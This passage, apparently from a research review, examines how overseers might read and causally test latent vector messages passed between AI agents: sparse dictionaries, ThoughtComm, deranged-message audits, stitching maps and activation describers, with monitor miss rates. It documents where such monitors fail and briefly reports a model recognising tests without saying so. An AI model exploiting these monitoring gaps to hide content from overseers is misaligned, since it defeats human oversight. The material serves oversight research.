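| 4 | 16.0 KB | 0.0116 | 49.77% | 27.78% | 35.98% |
| 8 | 32.1 KB | 0.0098 | 48.27% | 20.71% | 35.37% |
| 16 | 64.1 KB | 0.0098 | 48.99% | 21.72% | 37.80% |
| 32 | 128.3 KB | 0.0088 | 50.40% | 28.79% | 37.80% |

Using four features per position reduced the size of the messages 128-fold and left mean accuracy almost unchanged, but the individual results were uneven. Eight features reconstructed the messages more accurately than four, yet accuracy on the science questions was seven points lower. Each figure comes from a single run, so chance may account for much of the unevenness. Wu and Zhu do not claim that the compressed and original messages are equivalent.

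They also did not run the receiver without a message. If the receiver hardly used the original messages, its accuracy would barely change under almost any compression, including one that removed the content.

Most of the saving may be possible without sparse features. A Vision Wormhole message is designed to concentrate its content in 18 of its 1,026 positions. Sending only those positions, with two bytes per number instead of four, would take 18 × 512 × 2 = 18,432 bytes (18.0 KB), a 114-fold reduction without a dictionary. Wu and Zhu point this out and say they have not tested whether the receiver could rebuild the other positions.

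The other striking result is that only 50 of the 4,096 features were ever active, a count that comes from the dictionary with 16 features per position. It is tempting to think of the 50 as the words of a small private language. Wu and Zhu give three less exciting explanations:

- The messages may lie close to a subspace with few dimensions, so that a few dozen directions are enough to rebuild them.
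- Many positions may hold nearly the same vectors in every message.
- Training may have settled on a few features early and never made use of the rest.

Wu and Zhu also trained dictionaries with 64 to 4,096 features for a tenth as long, and the number of active features stayed between 48 and 50. So the number doesn't depend on the size of the dictionary, but this doesn't show which explanation is right. They suggest comparing the SAE with simpler compression methods and repeating the training from different starting points.

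None of the 50 features has a label, and readers could learn little about a message's topic from a list of its active features. Wu and Zhu pooled the features that appeared in each benchmark and compared the pools. On average, two benchmarks shared 90.6% of the features that appeared in either. The greatest overlap, 92.2%, was between school mathematics and writing code. Pooling exaggerates the similarity, because nearly all of the 50 features will appear at least once over hundreds of messages. Comparing how often or how strongly each feature was active might reveal differences that are lost in pooling.

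### Why compressible does not mean readable

A compressed file is smaller than the original document, but no one can read it without unpacking it. Compression depends on finding regularities in the data, and the shortest description of them may not match ideas that people have names for.

Suppose messages vary in only two respects, the difficulty of the problem and the sender's confidence. A message about a hard problem from a slightly confident sender can be written as (3, 1). One dictionary uses the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), with strengths of 3 and 1, and a labeller could name its features "difficulty" and "confidence". Another dictionary uses the directions (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71), with strengths of about 2.83 and 1.41. It also rebuilds the message from two features, but its first feature gets stronger when either difficulty or confidence rises, so neither name fits that feature.

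Sparsity favours the first dictionary if many messages vary only in difficulty, because the first dictionary needs one feature for them and the second needs two. If both quantities vary in every message, training doesn't favour either dictionary. Similarly, if Vision Wormhole messages fill a subspace of about 50 dimensions, many sets of 50 directions could rebuild them, but only a few of those sets might match anything a person would recognise.

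A list of active features would also leave out their strengths. There are about 4.9 trillion ways to choose 16 features from 50, so the choice conveys at most about 42 bits per position, less than three tokens of text. For all 18 positions, the limit is about 760 bits, compared with the 1,101 bits that *StateBridge* calculates for a 64-token message. Any further information in a message has to be in the strengths. An overseer would need to know both that a feature stands for difficulty and what a strength of 3 means compared with a strength of 1.

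This channel is a good candidate for labelling because it uses few features. At four features per position, the 18 positions have 72 active entries, which a person could look through, and the whole channel would need about 50 labels. Labelling the features from the questions the senders were working on would show whether they match recognisable ideas.

Even if a feature were labelled, its effect on the receiver would still need to be tested. Wu and Zhu came close to such a test when they removed every feature at the position reserved for style. The reconstruction error over the whole message rose 28-fold, while the positions reserved for meaning were unaffected. However, they did not check whether the receiver's answer changed. By their own standard, the features would count as units of communication only if they recurred in other training runs and altered the receiver's behaviour.

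### Shared and private "thoughts"

ThoughtComm has mathematical guarantees about what its autoencoder recovers, which is unusual in this field. The system adds a latent channel to a text debate in which several agents answer the same question, read one another's answers and try again. Before each new round, ThoughtComm takes the hidden state at the last token each agent wrote and joins these states into one vector, H. The autoencoder turns H into a list of numbers, Z, which Zheng and colleagues call thoughts.

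In the paper's illustration, two agents advise someone on how to get to the airport. The first recommends a car because of luggage and speed, and the second recommends a train because of speed and punctuality. Speed is a shared thought, while luggage and punctuality are each private to one agent.

To make this precise, Zheng and colleagues assume that the thoughts generate the states through some unknown function, H = f(Z). The Jacobian J of this function is a table of influences:

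Jᵢⱼ = ∂Hᵢ/∂Zⱼ

Each entry gives the change in one number of the joined state when one thought changes slightly. A thought belongs to an agent if it influences any part of that agent's state, and it is shared if it belongs to more than one agent. The autoencoder minimises

L = ‖H − f̂(Ẑ)‖² + ‖Ĵ‖₁

Here Ẑ is the recovered list, f̂ is the decoder, and the last term adds up the sizes of the decoder's influences. Training therefore favours few connections between thoughts and states. A crosscoder instead limits how many features are active at a time. ThoughtComm has no such limit. One of the experiments used 1,024 thoughts, so an overseer could have 1,024 values to interpret in every round.

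Each agent then receives only the thoughts that belong to it, weighted by how many agents share them. A small adapter converts these into vectors placed before the agent's next prompt. An agent's private thoughts therefore don't reach the others through this channel, but its written answer still reaches them.

Three theorems describe what a good fit would recover for any two agents:

| Theorem | Guarantee | In the airport example |
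|---|---|---|
| Shared thoughts | Recovery does not mix the thoughts both agents have with those only one has | Speed stays separate from luggage and punctuality |
| Private thoughts | Recovery does not mix one agent's private thoughts with any that the other has | Luggage stays separate from speed and punctuality |
| Structure | Recovery shows which thoughts influence which parts of each state, up to the order of the list | Both agents depend on speed, and only the first on luggage |

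If these guarantees held for real agents, an overseer could find out which agents depend on the same variable before anyone had labelled it. But the theorems don't provide labels for the recovered thoughts or guarantee that each one is a single idea. If both agents consider speed and cost, and the two thoughts influence the same parts of their states, the theorems allow one recovered thought to be speed plus cost and another to be speed minus cost. Zheng and colleagues say they aim for this coarser separation because their general assumptions don't allow full recovery.

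### Do real models meet the assumptions?

The function f has to be smooth and invertible, so that every combination of thoughts produces a different state. The joined state therefore needs at least as many numbers as there are thoughts. But under the superposition hypothesis, a model represents far more features than it has dimensions. Three agents with 2,048 numbers each have a joined state of 6,144 numbers, fewer than a fifth of SharedSAE's 32,768 features. Sparse features might still be recoverable in practice, as SAE researchers hope, but these theorems would not guarantee it.

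The influences must also vary enough across the data to reveal which thoughts affect which parts of the states. Zheng and colleagues regard this as a mild condition that rules out only degenerate cases, but it may be harder for an overseer to meet. If every training example is a mathematics problem, a thought about whether to refuse may never vary, and then the autoencoder can't learn to separate it.

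The theorems also require the fitted model to reproduce the distribution of states exactly and to use as few connections as possible. Real autoencoders leave some error, and ThoughtComm penalises the total size of the connections as a practical substitute for counting them. The theorems also assume unlimited data, whereas Zheng and colleagues trained the autoencoder and the adapter on 500 questions per benchmark.

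The claim that a thought is private is the most fragile, because a private thought must have no influence on any number in the other agent's state. In a debate, the agents read one another's answers, so an idea that began with one agent may leave a trace in all of them by the second round. A trained network also rarely produces influences of exactly zero, so someone has to decide how small an influence counts as none, and that decision would determine which thoughts look private.

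Zheng and colleagues tested the theorems on artificial data. They generated shared and private variables, combined them with a random invertible function and trained the autoencoder on the result. It separated the shared and private parts, while a version without the penalty on connections did not. In eight larger tests, with 124 to 1,024 variables, it recovered most of the variables well enough to pass the field's usual threshold. These tests show that the training method works on data generated by an invertible function with no more variables than observed numbers, but they don't show that language models produce such data.

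### A large gain from one vector

The tests on real models measured only how well the agents answered. Zheng and colleagues ran three agents through two rounds of debate and compared the results with a single model and with Multiagent Finetuning, which trains the agents themselves to take specialised roles. These are the accuracies on 500 problems from MATH, a benchmark of competition mathematics:

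| Model | Single model | Multiagent Finetuning | ThoughtComm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 45.8% | 71.2% | 85.0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 43.6% | 75.8% | 93.0% |
| Phi-4-mini | 63.8% | 60.2% | 74.6% |
| Llama-3-8B | 36.2% | 39.7% | 45.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 42.6% | 72.4% | 82.8% |

ThoughtComm also did better than Multiagent Finetuning on school mathematics for every model except Llama, which scored 68.4% with ThoughtComm and 69.2% with Multiagent Finetuning. With more rounds of debate, Multiagent Finetuning's accuracy fell, while ThoughtComm's held steady or improved.

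It is hard to tell how much the thoughts contributed to these large gains. Each agent received a single extra vector, and using up to 16 changed accuracy by less than five percent. Training rewarded the adapter when a short continuation was fluent and similar to what the model would have written without the vector, not for passing on another agent's reasoning. Such a vector is unlikely to have taken Qwen3-1.7B from 43.6% to 93.0% by conveying thoughts alone, particularly since the agents also read one another's answers.

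Zheng and colleagues did not report the comparison that would help most, an otherwise identical debate without the extra vector. Adding a vector can change how a model responds regardless of what the vector contains, for instance by making the model write longer solutions. The thoughts recovered from real models also have no labels; luggage, speed and punctuality come from the illustration. *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?* (Zhang and Emu, 2026) compares earlier work on latent communication and lists ThoughtComm among the systems evaluated without any intervention on the message itself.

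## How can an overseer test a reading?

To test a reading, an experimenter replaces or alters the message while keeping the receiver's model and prompt the same. Suppose that in the tile problem only the planner knows that the tiles are half a metre wide. It sends its vectors, the solver answers 48, and the dictionary shows features labelled "area", "division" and "half". The overseer might conclude that the planner told the solver the width of the tiles. That conclusion combines three claims:

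- The message affects the solver's answer.
- The specific content of this message affects the answer.
- The labels describe that content.

The message might help only because any extra vectors make the solver write a longer solution. Or the solver might use the width of the tiles, while the feature labelled "half" reflects that the planner was halfway through its plan.

### Replacing the whole message

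Tests of the first two claims compare the receiver's answers under different messages. A matched message is the one the sender made for the current example, and a deranged message is one it made for a different example. If A is the receiver's accuracy, then

presence effect = A(matched) − A(none)

content effect = A(matched) − A(deranged)

The experimenter can also change one fact in the sender's prompt and have the sender generate a new message. For example, if the experimenter changes the tile width in the planner's prompt to one metre, the solver's answer should change from 48 to 12, even though the solver's prompt stays the same.

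Deranged messages are a better control than random vectors because they are real messages, shuffled within a test set so that each goes to a different example. Random vectors can affect a receiver unpredictably. When Yang and colleagues replaced latent messages with noise of the same length, average accuracy fell from 72.92% to 43.18% with Qwen3-4B but rose from 64.20% to 81.43% with Qwen3-8B.

*Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents* reports all of these tests. Diffusion language models write by repeatedly revising a masked draft instead of adding one token at a time. The sender compresses its internal state into four vectors of 128 numbers, and small trained adapters connect the frozen models. The most realistic test used 1,000 eight-option science questions that each take two facts to answer. Each agent received one of the facts and four irrelevant ones, and only the receiver's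 answer counted.

| Task | No message | Matched | Deranged | Answers that followed a substituted fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following a chain of invented facts | 8.6% | 72.9% | 9.3% | 72.9% |
| Requesting a code from another agent's table | 9.8% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Science questions with split facts | 72.6% | 80.8% | 46.8% | Not reported |

On the science questions, the presence effect is 80.8 − 72.6 = 8.2 points, with a 95% interval of 5.7 to 10.7. The content effect is 80.8 − 46.8 = 34.0 points, with an interval of 30.7 to 37.2. The receiver clearly responds to the message's content, but 25.8 of the 34 points come from the harm done by a wrong message and only 8.2 from the benefit of communicating.

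These figures don't show what the messages contain. The researchers trained the sender's adapter so that a classifier could identify the correct option from the message, and they took deranged messages from questions with a different correct option. A message might therefore convey little more than that the answer is option C. An overseer who read that message as a fact about photosynthesis would be wrong, but the three accuracies would be the same as if the reading were right.

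Substituting a fact is a more informative test because the overseer can predict a particular new answer. In the task with invented facts, the receiver changed its answer in 89.4% of cases and chose the predicted answer in 72.9%. Each task used a separately trained adapter, so the results show that specific content can pass between agents, but not that it does so in every latent system.

### What two causal audits found

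Zhang and Emu applied similar tests to LatentMAS, in which copies of one model pass each other KV caches. They split the overall effect of a message into two parts:

A(matched) − A(none) = [A(deranged) − A(none)] + [A(matched) − A(deranged)]

The first part is the effect of receiving a message from the wrong example, and the second is the content effect. All figures are in percentage points.

| Model and benchmark | Overall effect | Effect of a deranged message | Content effect |
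|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, school mathematics | −1.00 | −6.17 | +5.17 |
| Qwen3-8B, school mathematics | +1.67 | +3.96 | −2.29 |
| Qwen3-4B, competition mathematics | +15.00 | +8.33 | +6.67 |
| Qwen3-8B, competition mathematics | +10.00 | +8.13 | +1.88 |

On school mathematics, a message from the wrong problem lowered Qwen3-4B's accuracy by about six points, and the right content recovered most of that loss, so messages had little effect on overall accuracy. For Qwen3-8B on competition mathematics, most of the gain remained when the message came from another problem. The samples were small, with 40 to 100 problems per row, and the interval for the effect of the right content on Qwen3-8B includes zero.

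Zhang and Emu also had the receiver make a message for itself, using the same amount of computation. On school mathematics, Qwen3-4B scored 2 points higher with its own message than with the sender's, though the interval again includes zero. So the right content can help even when there is no sign that it had to come from a second agent.

*When Does Latent Communication Pay?* (Cheng, Das and Ramnath, 2026) used larger samples and varied whether the receiver needed the sender's information. In one setting, the sender read four pairings of invented seven-letter words, and the receiver had to pick the partner of one word from four options. With LatentMAS on Qwen3-8B, the receiver was right in all 1,500 trials. When the sender had read pairings that couldn't answer the question, the receiver was right 24% of the time, about the same as guessing. With deranged messages, it was right 11% of the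 time, and about 64% of the time it chose the correct option for the example the message came from.

The same system gave a very different result on standard benchmarks, where the receiver could see the whole question. On school mathematics, Qwen3-8B scored 93.68% with both matched and deranged messages. On medical exam questions, it scored 75.20% with matched messages and 74.80% with deranged ones, but setting the whole cache to zero lowered the score by 14.7 points. An overseer who compared the message only with a zeroed cache would have wrongly concluded that the message's specific content mattered.

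Across seven combinations of Qwen3 models and benchmarks, Cheng and colleagues ruled out a content effect larger than 2.8 points in either direction. They chose that margin because it was the average gain over text reported for LatentMAS. Their estimate for Qwen3-4B on school mathematics was 1.52 points, compared with Zhang and Emu's 5.17. The two audits used different settings, but Cheng and colleagues ran 500 problems five times, so their estimate is more precise.

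Another test used C2C, a trained link between different models, with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as the sender and Qwen3-8B as the receiver. On the invented words, the receiver was right 23.0% of the time with matched messages and 22.7% with deranged ones. It was almost always right when given the pairings as text. The released link evidently failed to deliver these facts, though it may convey other kinds of content. KVComm, which passes on only some of the cache's layers, scored 31.6% with matched messages and 22.6% with deranged ones.

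With C2C, an overseer who read only the sender could have correctly detected facts that the receiver never got.

### When there is little to read

If the receiver does as well with messages from other examples as with matched ones, it isn't using content specific to the example, and a reading of that content would explain nothing about its answers. LatentMAS on standard benchmarks seems close to this case.

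*On the Role of Learned Alignment Matrices in LatentMAS* replaced the matrix that converts output vectors to input vectors with an identity map, which leaves each vector unchanged. Accuracy did not fall significantly on any of three benchmarks, but this result is easy to overread. The paper describes the matrix as trained, whereas Zou and colleagues describe LatentMAS as training-free and compute the matrix from the model's existing weights.

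Yang and colleagues' measurements suggest why an identity map can work. Some models, such as Qwen3-4B, use the same vectors for input and output, so the matrix is already almost an identity map. Qwen3-8B uses different vectors, but its matrix fits so badly that removing it helps. In both cases the result is about the matrix and doesn't show that the messages are empty. The study also found that agents did as well on mathematics and science with no transfer, which is better evidence that those messages held little of use.

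Even then, the conclusion applies only to what the researchers measured, so an overseer should repeat the tests on requests that the agents ought to refuse. Deranged messages are not a sufficient control for these tests, because if the trained link of Huzaifa and colleagues makes the solver more likely to answer, whatever the planner sends, a deranged message would do as much harm as a matched one. Only a comparison with text or no message would reveal the problem.

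### Testing whether the labels are right

When the content does matter, the overseer still has to show that the labels describe it, and accurate reconstruction is not enough to show this. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) makes this argument about a method that turns an activation into English and then back into an activation. If the reconstruction succeeds, the English text contains enough information to identify the original activation, but it may still describe that activation wrongly.

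Four further tests could connect a reading to the receiver's behaviour. Here the residue is whatever the labelled shared features leave out.

| Test | Control | What failure would mean | Run on a sparse code of agents' messages? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliver only the reconstruction from labelled features | The original matched and deranged messages, and a reconstructed deranged message | The receiver uses content that the labelled features omit | Partly, by Wu and Zhu, with unlabelled features and without these controls |
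| Deliver only the residue | A message with equally large unlabelled parts removed | The receiver can get the content without the labelled features | No known study |
| Change one named feature and predict the effect | An equally large change to an unrelated feature | The label is wrong, or other parts of the message hold the same content | No known study |
| Have a judge predict the receiver's answer from the labels | Labels from a deranged message | The labels are wrong or too vague, or the judge is not capable enough | No known study |

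Wu and Zhu's removal of features at one position doesn't count as the third test, because they didn't measure the receiver's response.

#### Keeping or removing the labelled features

Within a single model, *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?* (2026) feeds an SAE's reconstruction to the later layers to get the model's predictions. With messages, the overseer can deliver the reconstruction to the receiver and calculate how much of the content effect it restores:

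restored share = [A(reconstruction) − A(deranged)] / [A(matched) − A(deranged)]

On the split science questions, a reconstruction that gave 77.4% accuracy would restore (77.4 − 46.8) / 34.0 = 0.9 of the effect. The formula is unreliable when matched and deranged messages give nearly the same accuracy, because the denominator is close to zero. Wu and Zhu reported no deranged baseline, so the restored share can't be calculated for their reconstructions.

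Zhang and Emu define a similar score for parts of a message. They start with a deranged message, put back selected parts of the matched one, and measure how far the probability of the correct answer recovers. They describe the parts as stretches of the sequence or sections of a cache, but an overseer could put back named features instead.

A high restored share doesn't show that the labels are correct, because the solver receives the features' directions and strengths, not their labels. If the overseer had mislabelled the "half" feature as "measurement", the solver would still have answered 48.

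An overseer can test for content outside the labelled features by delivering only the residue. If the solver still answers 48, the residue also conveys the tile width. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) treats keeping the selected parts and deleting them as separate criteria, called sufficiency and comprehensiveness. If the content is in both the labelled features and the residue, either one alone could produce the right answer. The labels would then describe something the solver can use, but blocking those features might not block the content.

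A residue on its own may also be unlike anything the receiver has processed. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) requires, for an explanation to be faithful, that the model has trained on the kinds of altered states used in the test. An overseer could reduce the problem by swapping the residues of two real messages. For example, the overseer could combine the labelled features from the half-metre problem with the residue from the one-metre problem. If the solver then answers 12, it is following the residue.

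#### Changing one feature

To test a single label, the overseer changes the strength of feature i from fᵢ to fᵢ′ and leaves the rest of the message m alone:

m′ = m + (fᵢ′ − fᵢ)dᵢ

This keeps the reconstruction error in the message. Otherwise, a change in the output might come from losing the error rather than from the feature. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) also keeps the error when testing features inside one model, computing it once and holding it fixed while switching features off. If the dictionary reads the planner's states, the overseer would make the change in those states and let the link convert the result.

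Šekrst and Geld describe a successful test from Anthropic's work on Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the model was asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, a "Texas" feature was active and the model answered "Austin". When the researchers replaced that feature with one for California, the answer changed to "Sacramento". The equivalent test in the tile problem would be to replace "half" with "one" and predict that the answer changes to 12.

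The overseer should write down the prediction before running the test. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) trains models to predict both whether an output will change after an intervention and what the new output will be. The new output is much harder to guess, since almost any large disturbance might change an answer.

Some wrong labels would still pass. Šekrst and Geld discuss a state that researchers interpret as a model's belief that it is being tested. The published experiments would have given the same results if the state instead represented that a prompt looks artificial. An overseer therefore needs cases where competing labels predict different things. If "half" means that the planner is halfway through its plan, strengthening it in a finished plan shouldn't change the width the solver uses.

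#### Predicting the answer from the labels

A reading can pass the other three tests even if its labels are too vague to be useful, so the overseer also needs a test whose result depends on the labels' wording. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) proposes that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict how a model will behave on related inputs. For a latent message, a judge, either a person or another language model, would read the solver's prompt and the active labels, then predict the solver's answer. The labels "area", "division" and "measurement" wouldn't help the judge choose between 48 and 12, but "half-metre length" would.

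The judge might do well without learning anything from the message. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) found that for some tasks, descriptions of a model's activations added nothing to what was already in the model's input. The overseer should therefore use facts that only the sender has, and compare the judge's success with matched and deranged labels:

gain from reading = P(correct prediction | matched labels) − P(correct prediction | deranged labels)

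A prediction is correct if it matches the solver's answer, even if that answer is wrong. Otherwise a judge that is good at arithmetic could score well by solving the problem. To check that the judge is capable enough, the overseer can also give it the private fact in plain text. If the judge still fails, its failure with the labels is only weak evidence against the dictionary.

The facts should involve ordinary concepts such as colours, places or sizes. The invented words that Cheng and colleagues used are excellent for testing a channel, but they would be an unfair test of a dictionary trained on web pages, which would probably have no features for them.

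### A proposed order for the tests

No known study has combined these tests to check a reading of messages between agents. The following procedure is a proposal:

1. Give the sender ordinary facts that the receiver lacks, and use matched, deranged and substituted messages to confirm that the receiver relies on them.
2. Deliver the reconstruction from labelled features, then the residue, and exchange residues between messages.
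3. Change named features, with predictions written in advance and unrelated features as controls.
4. Have a judge predict the receiver's answers from matched and deranged labels.
5. Measure how often the reading is wrong on new messages with known content.

The order matters because an early failure makes later results hard to interpret. With C2C and the invented words, a judge would have failed at step 4 even with perfect labels for the sender's states, because the facts never reached the receiver. The overseer should also test the labels on messages that were not used to write them.

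### How often is the reading wrong?

The first four steps can show that a reading is usually informative, but an overseer also has to judge how likely a single message is to contain something, such as a harmful request, when the dictionary shows no sign of it. This requires two error rates, measured on messages whose content the experimenter knows. The miss rate is the share of messages containing the content in which the reading does not show it. The false-alarm rate is the share of messages without the content in which the reading shows it.

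Suppose 10 of 10,000 messages pass on a harmful request, and the reader has a miss rate of 20% and a false-alarm rate of 1%. It finds 8 of the 10 and also flags about 100 harmless messages, so only about 7% of its alarms are real. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much work it takes to check about 108 messages and how much harm the two missed ones could do. A low false-alarm rate alone doesn't show that a reader works, because a reader that never raised an alarm would have a false-alarm rate of zero.

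The miss and false-alarm rates also depend on how strongly a feature must activate to count as present. Lowering this threshold reduces misses but adds false alarms, so the overseer should choose it on one set of messages and measure both rates on another. *Beyond the Transcript* (Kaur, Chari and colleagues, 2026) includes an SAE in a monitor for latent messages, but it reports how well the monitor's scores separate two groups of messages overall, not the monitor's miss and false-alarm rates at a fixed threshold.

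Small test sets can hide a serious miss rate. If a reader finds the content in all 100 messages that contain it, the true miss rate could still be as high as about 3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 such messages with no misses.

Putting a fact in the sender's prompt doesn't guarantee that the message contains it, since the sender may ignore the fact or the link may lose it. The safest positive examples are messages where replacing the fact with a different one changes the receiver's answer as predicted. For negative examples, the sender should never have had the fact.

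An overseer would need separate error rates for each kind of message and each pair of models, and would have to remeasure them after a link is retrained. Messages made from written plans are the easiest to test, but a low miss rate on them would be weak evidence of a low miss rate on hidden steps, which may fit the dictionary much less well.

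## Would translating messages into another model's space or into words work better?

A shared dictionary is one way to read a latent message, so its error rates matter mostly relative to those of other methods. An overseer could translate the sender's hidden states into the space of a model that already has labelled tools, or train a language model to describe them in words. Checking for a few known concerns or requiring a text copy of every message would be simpler.

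| Method | What the overseer needs | What it produces | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared dictionary | Text run through all the models, and labels | A list of features and an error | A label may be wrong, and a missing concept has no entry |
| Translation into another model's space | Text run through both models, and a tool for the target model | A vector for that tool to read | Content that the target model doesn't represent may disappear |
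| Description in words | Many hidden states, usually with questions and answers | Sentences | The describer may be guessing |
| Probes | Labelled examples of each concern | One score per concern | A probe may detect a surface cue, and covers nothing else |
| Text copy | A sender that writes out each message | Ordinary text | The receiver may use something else |

### Translating one model's states

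A stitching map is a learned translation between two models' hidden states. It usually multiplies model B's state h by a matrix T and adds a constant vector b, which gives an estimate of model A's state on the same text. If the overseer has a probe for model A that measures how far a state extends along a direction w, the same probe can now score model B:

score = w · (Th + b)

The overseer can reuse a labelled SAE in the same way. It translates B's state into A's space, applies A's encoder, and uses A's labels to interpret the result.

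Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, trained maps between a smaller and a larger model in each of three families. On eight classification tasks, probes trained on the smaller Pythia model worked about as well on the larger model's translated states as probes trained directly on the larger model. Steering directions transferred less reliably. A direction that made one Gemma model answer in a given language worked well in the other model for some languages but poorly for others.

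Whole SAEs transferred poorly without further training, leaving up to 42% of the variance unexplained in the Gemma pair. Starting a new SAE from a transferred one saved 30% to 50% of the computation in the Pythia pair, but the overseer would then have to recheck the old labels. Features for sentence structure usually transferred, but features for particular meanings tended to transfer either well or badly, so an overseer couldn't assume that a feature for harmful requests would transfer well.

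Translating a message into another model's space can lose content, as the earlier two-feature example shows. Model A's state was (2.6, 0.8), with both features active, but model B had no direction for feature 2. A perfect translation into B's space is B's own state on the same text, (0, 2, 0), and no tool built for B could detect feature 2 in it.

Translating a state there and back doesn't reliably reveal such a loss. Chen, Merullo and colleagues also trained their two maps to undo each other. Translating Gemma 2 2B's states into the 9B model's space and back raised the 2B model's cross-entropy by less than 1%, but the 9B model's cross-entropy rose by 39% when it had to continue from the translated states. A map can apparently keep information in a form that the return map can recover but the target model can't use well.

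Ognev and colleagues found that their shared dictionary rebuilt the target model's state more accurately than the best linear stitching map in all twelve directions between their four models. But their published cross-model scores use features selected using all four models together, so the advantage might be smaller for an overseer who has only the sender's state.

### One common space for many models

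Translating directly between any two models in a team of five takes 20 separate maps, one for each direction. *One Adapter Pair per Model* replaces these maps with a common space of 3,072 dimensions and gives each model one adapter into the space and one out of it. The adapters learn to recover each model's state from the common space and to rebuild one model's state from another's. A further training term pulls different models' vectors for the same text together and pushes those for different texts apart.

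To add a model, the researchers freeze the common space and train only the new adapters, using the average of the existing models' vectors as the target. For OLMo, 10,000 text positions were enough to match almost every text correctly.

They trained one set of probes on the pooled states of four models. These shared probes averaged 0.966 over nine properties, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, and probes trained on each model separately averaged 0.963. When applied unchanged to OLMo, the shared probes averaged 0.959, and the one that separates harmful from harmless requests scored 0.970. Some of the tests were easy, though. The toxicity probe had to distinguish toxic online comments from news articles, so it might have succeeded by recognising news.

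The single SAE trained on the common space is somewhat less accurate than each model's own SAE. Replacing a state with its reconstruction raised cross-entropy by 0.19 to 0.40 with the single SAE, compared with 0.06 to 0.13 with each model's own.

The method does not work with every model. The researchers first fitted a linear map between Llama-3.2-3B and each of nine candidate models, then measured how often the correct state, out of 4,096, was the one closest to the translated state. The rate was at least 98.6% for four candidates and at most 4.7% for the other five, which included Gemma-3-4B and Mistral-7B. An overseer of a team that included any of those five would need a different method.

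A tool for the target model can also add its own content. The researchers gave Llama and Qwen an unfinished sentence about which AI model was speaking. Llama continued it by denying that it was an AI model. When they put Llama's translated state into Qwen and let Qwen continue, Qwen wrote "I am Qwen". Qwen's own states for the rest of the sentence may have contributed, but the example shows why an overseer shouldn't treat the target model's continuation as the sender's message.

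### Training a model to describe activations

A description in words needs no list of features. LatentQA, an early method of this kind, trains a describer in three steps, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) sets out:

1. A language model writes a prompt that gives the target model a known property, such as a persona or a goal, along with a question and answer about that property.
2. The researchers run the prompt through the target model and record its hidden states.
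3. They train the describer to give the right answer from the hidden states and the question, without the prompt.

Activation oracles extend this to a wider mix of tasks. An oracle is a fine-tuned copy of the model it reads. It receives the hidden states in reserved positions in its prompt (*When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, 2026). Training uses about a million examples and took 10 GPU-hours for Qwen3-8B in *Activation Oracles* (2025). Those oracles could read fine-tuned versions of their base models without retraining. According to *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), activation oracles have recovered secrets that researchers had trained into a model and that never appeared in its conversations.

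Agents built on different model families need a describer that can read hidden states from another family. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026) uses Qwen3-4B as the describer and trains an adapter for each model and layer. Its answers about Llama-3.1-8B's states scored 0.369 for similarity in meaning to the reference answers, close to the 0.379 that Llama achieved when trained to describe its own states. Identical text would score about 1. The method also worked on Gemma-3-4B, which had failed the screening test for the common space, so a model can still be readable when a linear map fails. The researchers say the method is still weak at recovering fine details, and they tested it on passages of at most 64 tokens.

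Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, removed the need for questions. Their natural language autoencoder (NLA), the method that Šekrst and Geld criticise, pairs a verbalizer that describes a hidden state with a reconstructor that rebuilds the state from the description. Reinforcement learning rewards the verbalizer when the rebuilt state is close to the original. After training, the NLAs explained 60% to 80% of the variance. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions included signs that the model recognised a test without saying so. These signs became more common when the researchers steered the model towards believing it was being tested, and less common when they steered it away from that belief.

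In the common-space work, other models' translated states were also passed to an NLA made for Qwen2.5-7B. A classifier identified which of nine topics or behaviours a description came from 95.3% of the time for Qwen2.5-7B's own states and 84.9% of the time for OLMo's. Nearly all of OLMo's loss was in sentiment, which the classifier recognised in only 6% of cases. A probe in the common space did detect OLMo's sentiment, so the information was lost during translation or description, and nothing in the fluent text would have alerted an overseer to the loss.

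### When the describer guesses

Suppose an overseer asks a describer how wide the tiles in the planner's message are. The describer might answer "half a metre" because the hidden state contains that width or because it is a plausible size for a tile, and the answer would read the same in both cases.

*Universal Activation Verbalizer* tested how much a trained describer can contribute by itself by removing the hidden states. The describer still did much better than an untrained model at classification questions, where knowing the usual answers helps, but it was much weaker at recovering facts or summarising the text.

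The question put to an oracle can prompt it to guess. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked an oracle about a request to bypass electronic locks, it gave a false explanation about memorable brand names. NLAs are not asked a question, but their output also contains fabricated details. For a text about Korean historical records, one NLA's output named a chronicle that the text never mentioned. Claims were more often right when they were about the general theme rather than specifics, or when they recurred at several token positions. NLAs are therefore more useful for finding a message's topic than for checking whether it specified 10 milligrams or 100.

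*Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) cites safety tests in which about half of the oracles' free-text answers were too vague to check. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) made answers less vague and less likely to be invented by using better training questions, states from several layers and text written by the target model. They also found that oracles based on Qwen often answer "No" by default. On one sycophancy task, an oracle's yes-or-no answers were right only half the time, although the probabilities behind them separated the cases with a score of 0.83. An overseer who asked whether a message contained a harmful request and read only the answer could be falsely reassured by a default "No".

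Sampling several answers improves accuracy. In a test where a model hid a secret word, single answers were right 46.6% of the time. When Bauer and colleagues accepted only answers that at least eight of ten samples agreed on, accuracy rose to 94.3%, but only 19.4% of cases had such an answer.

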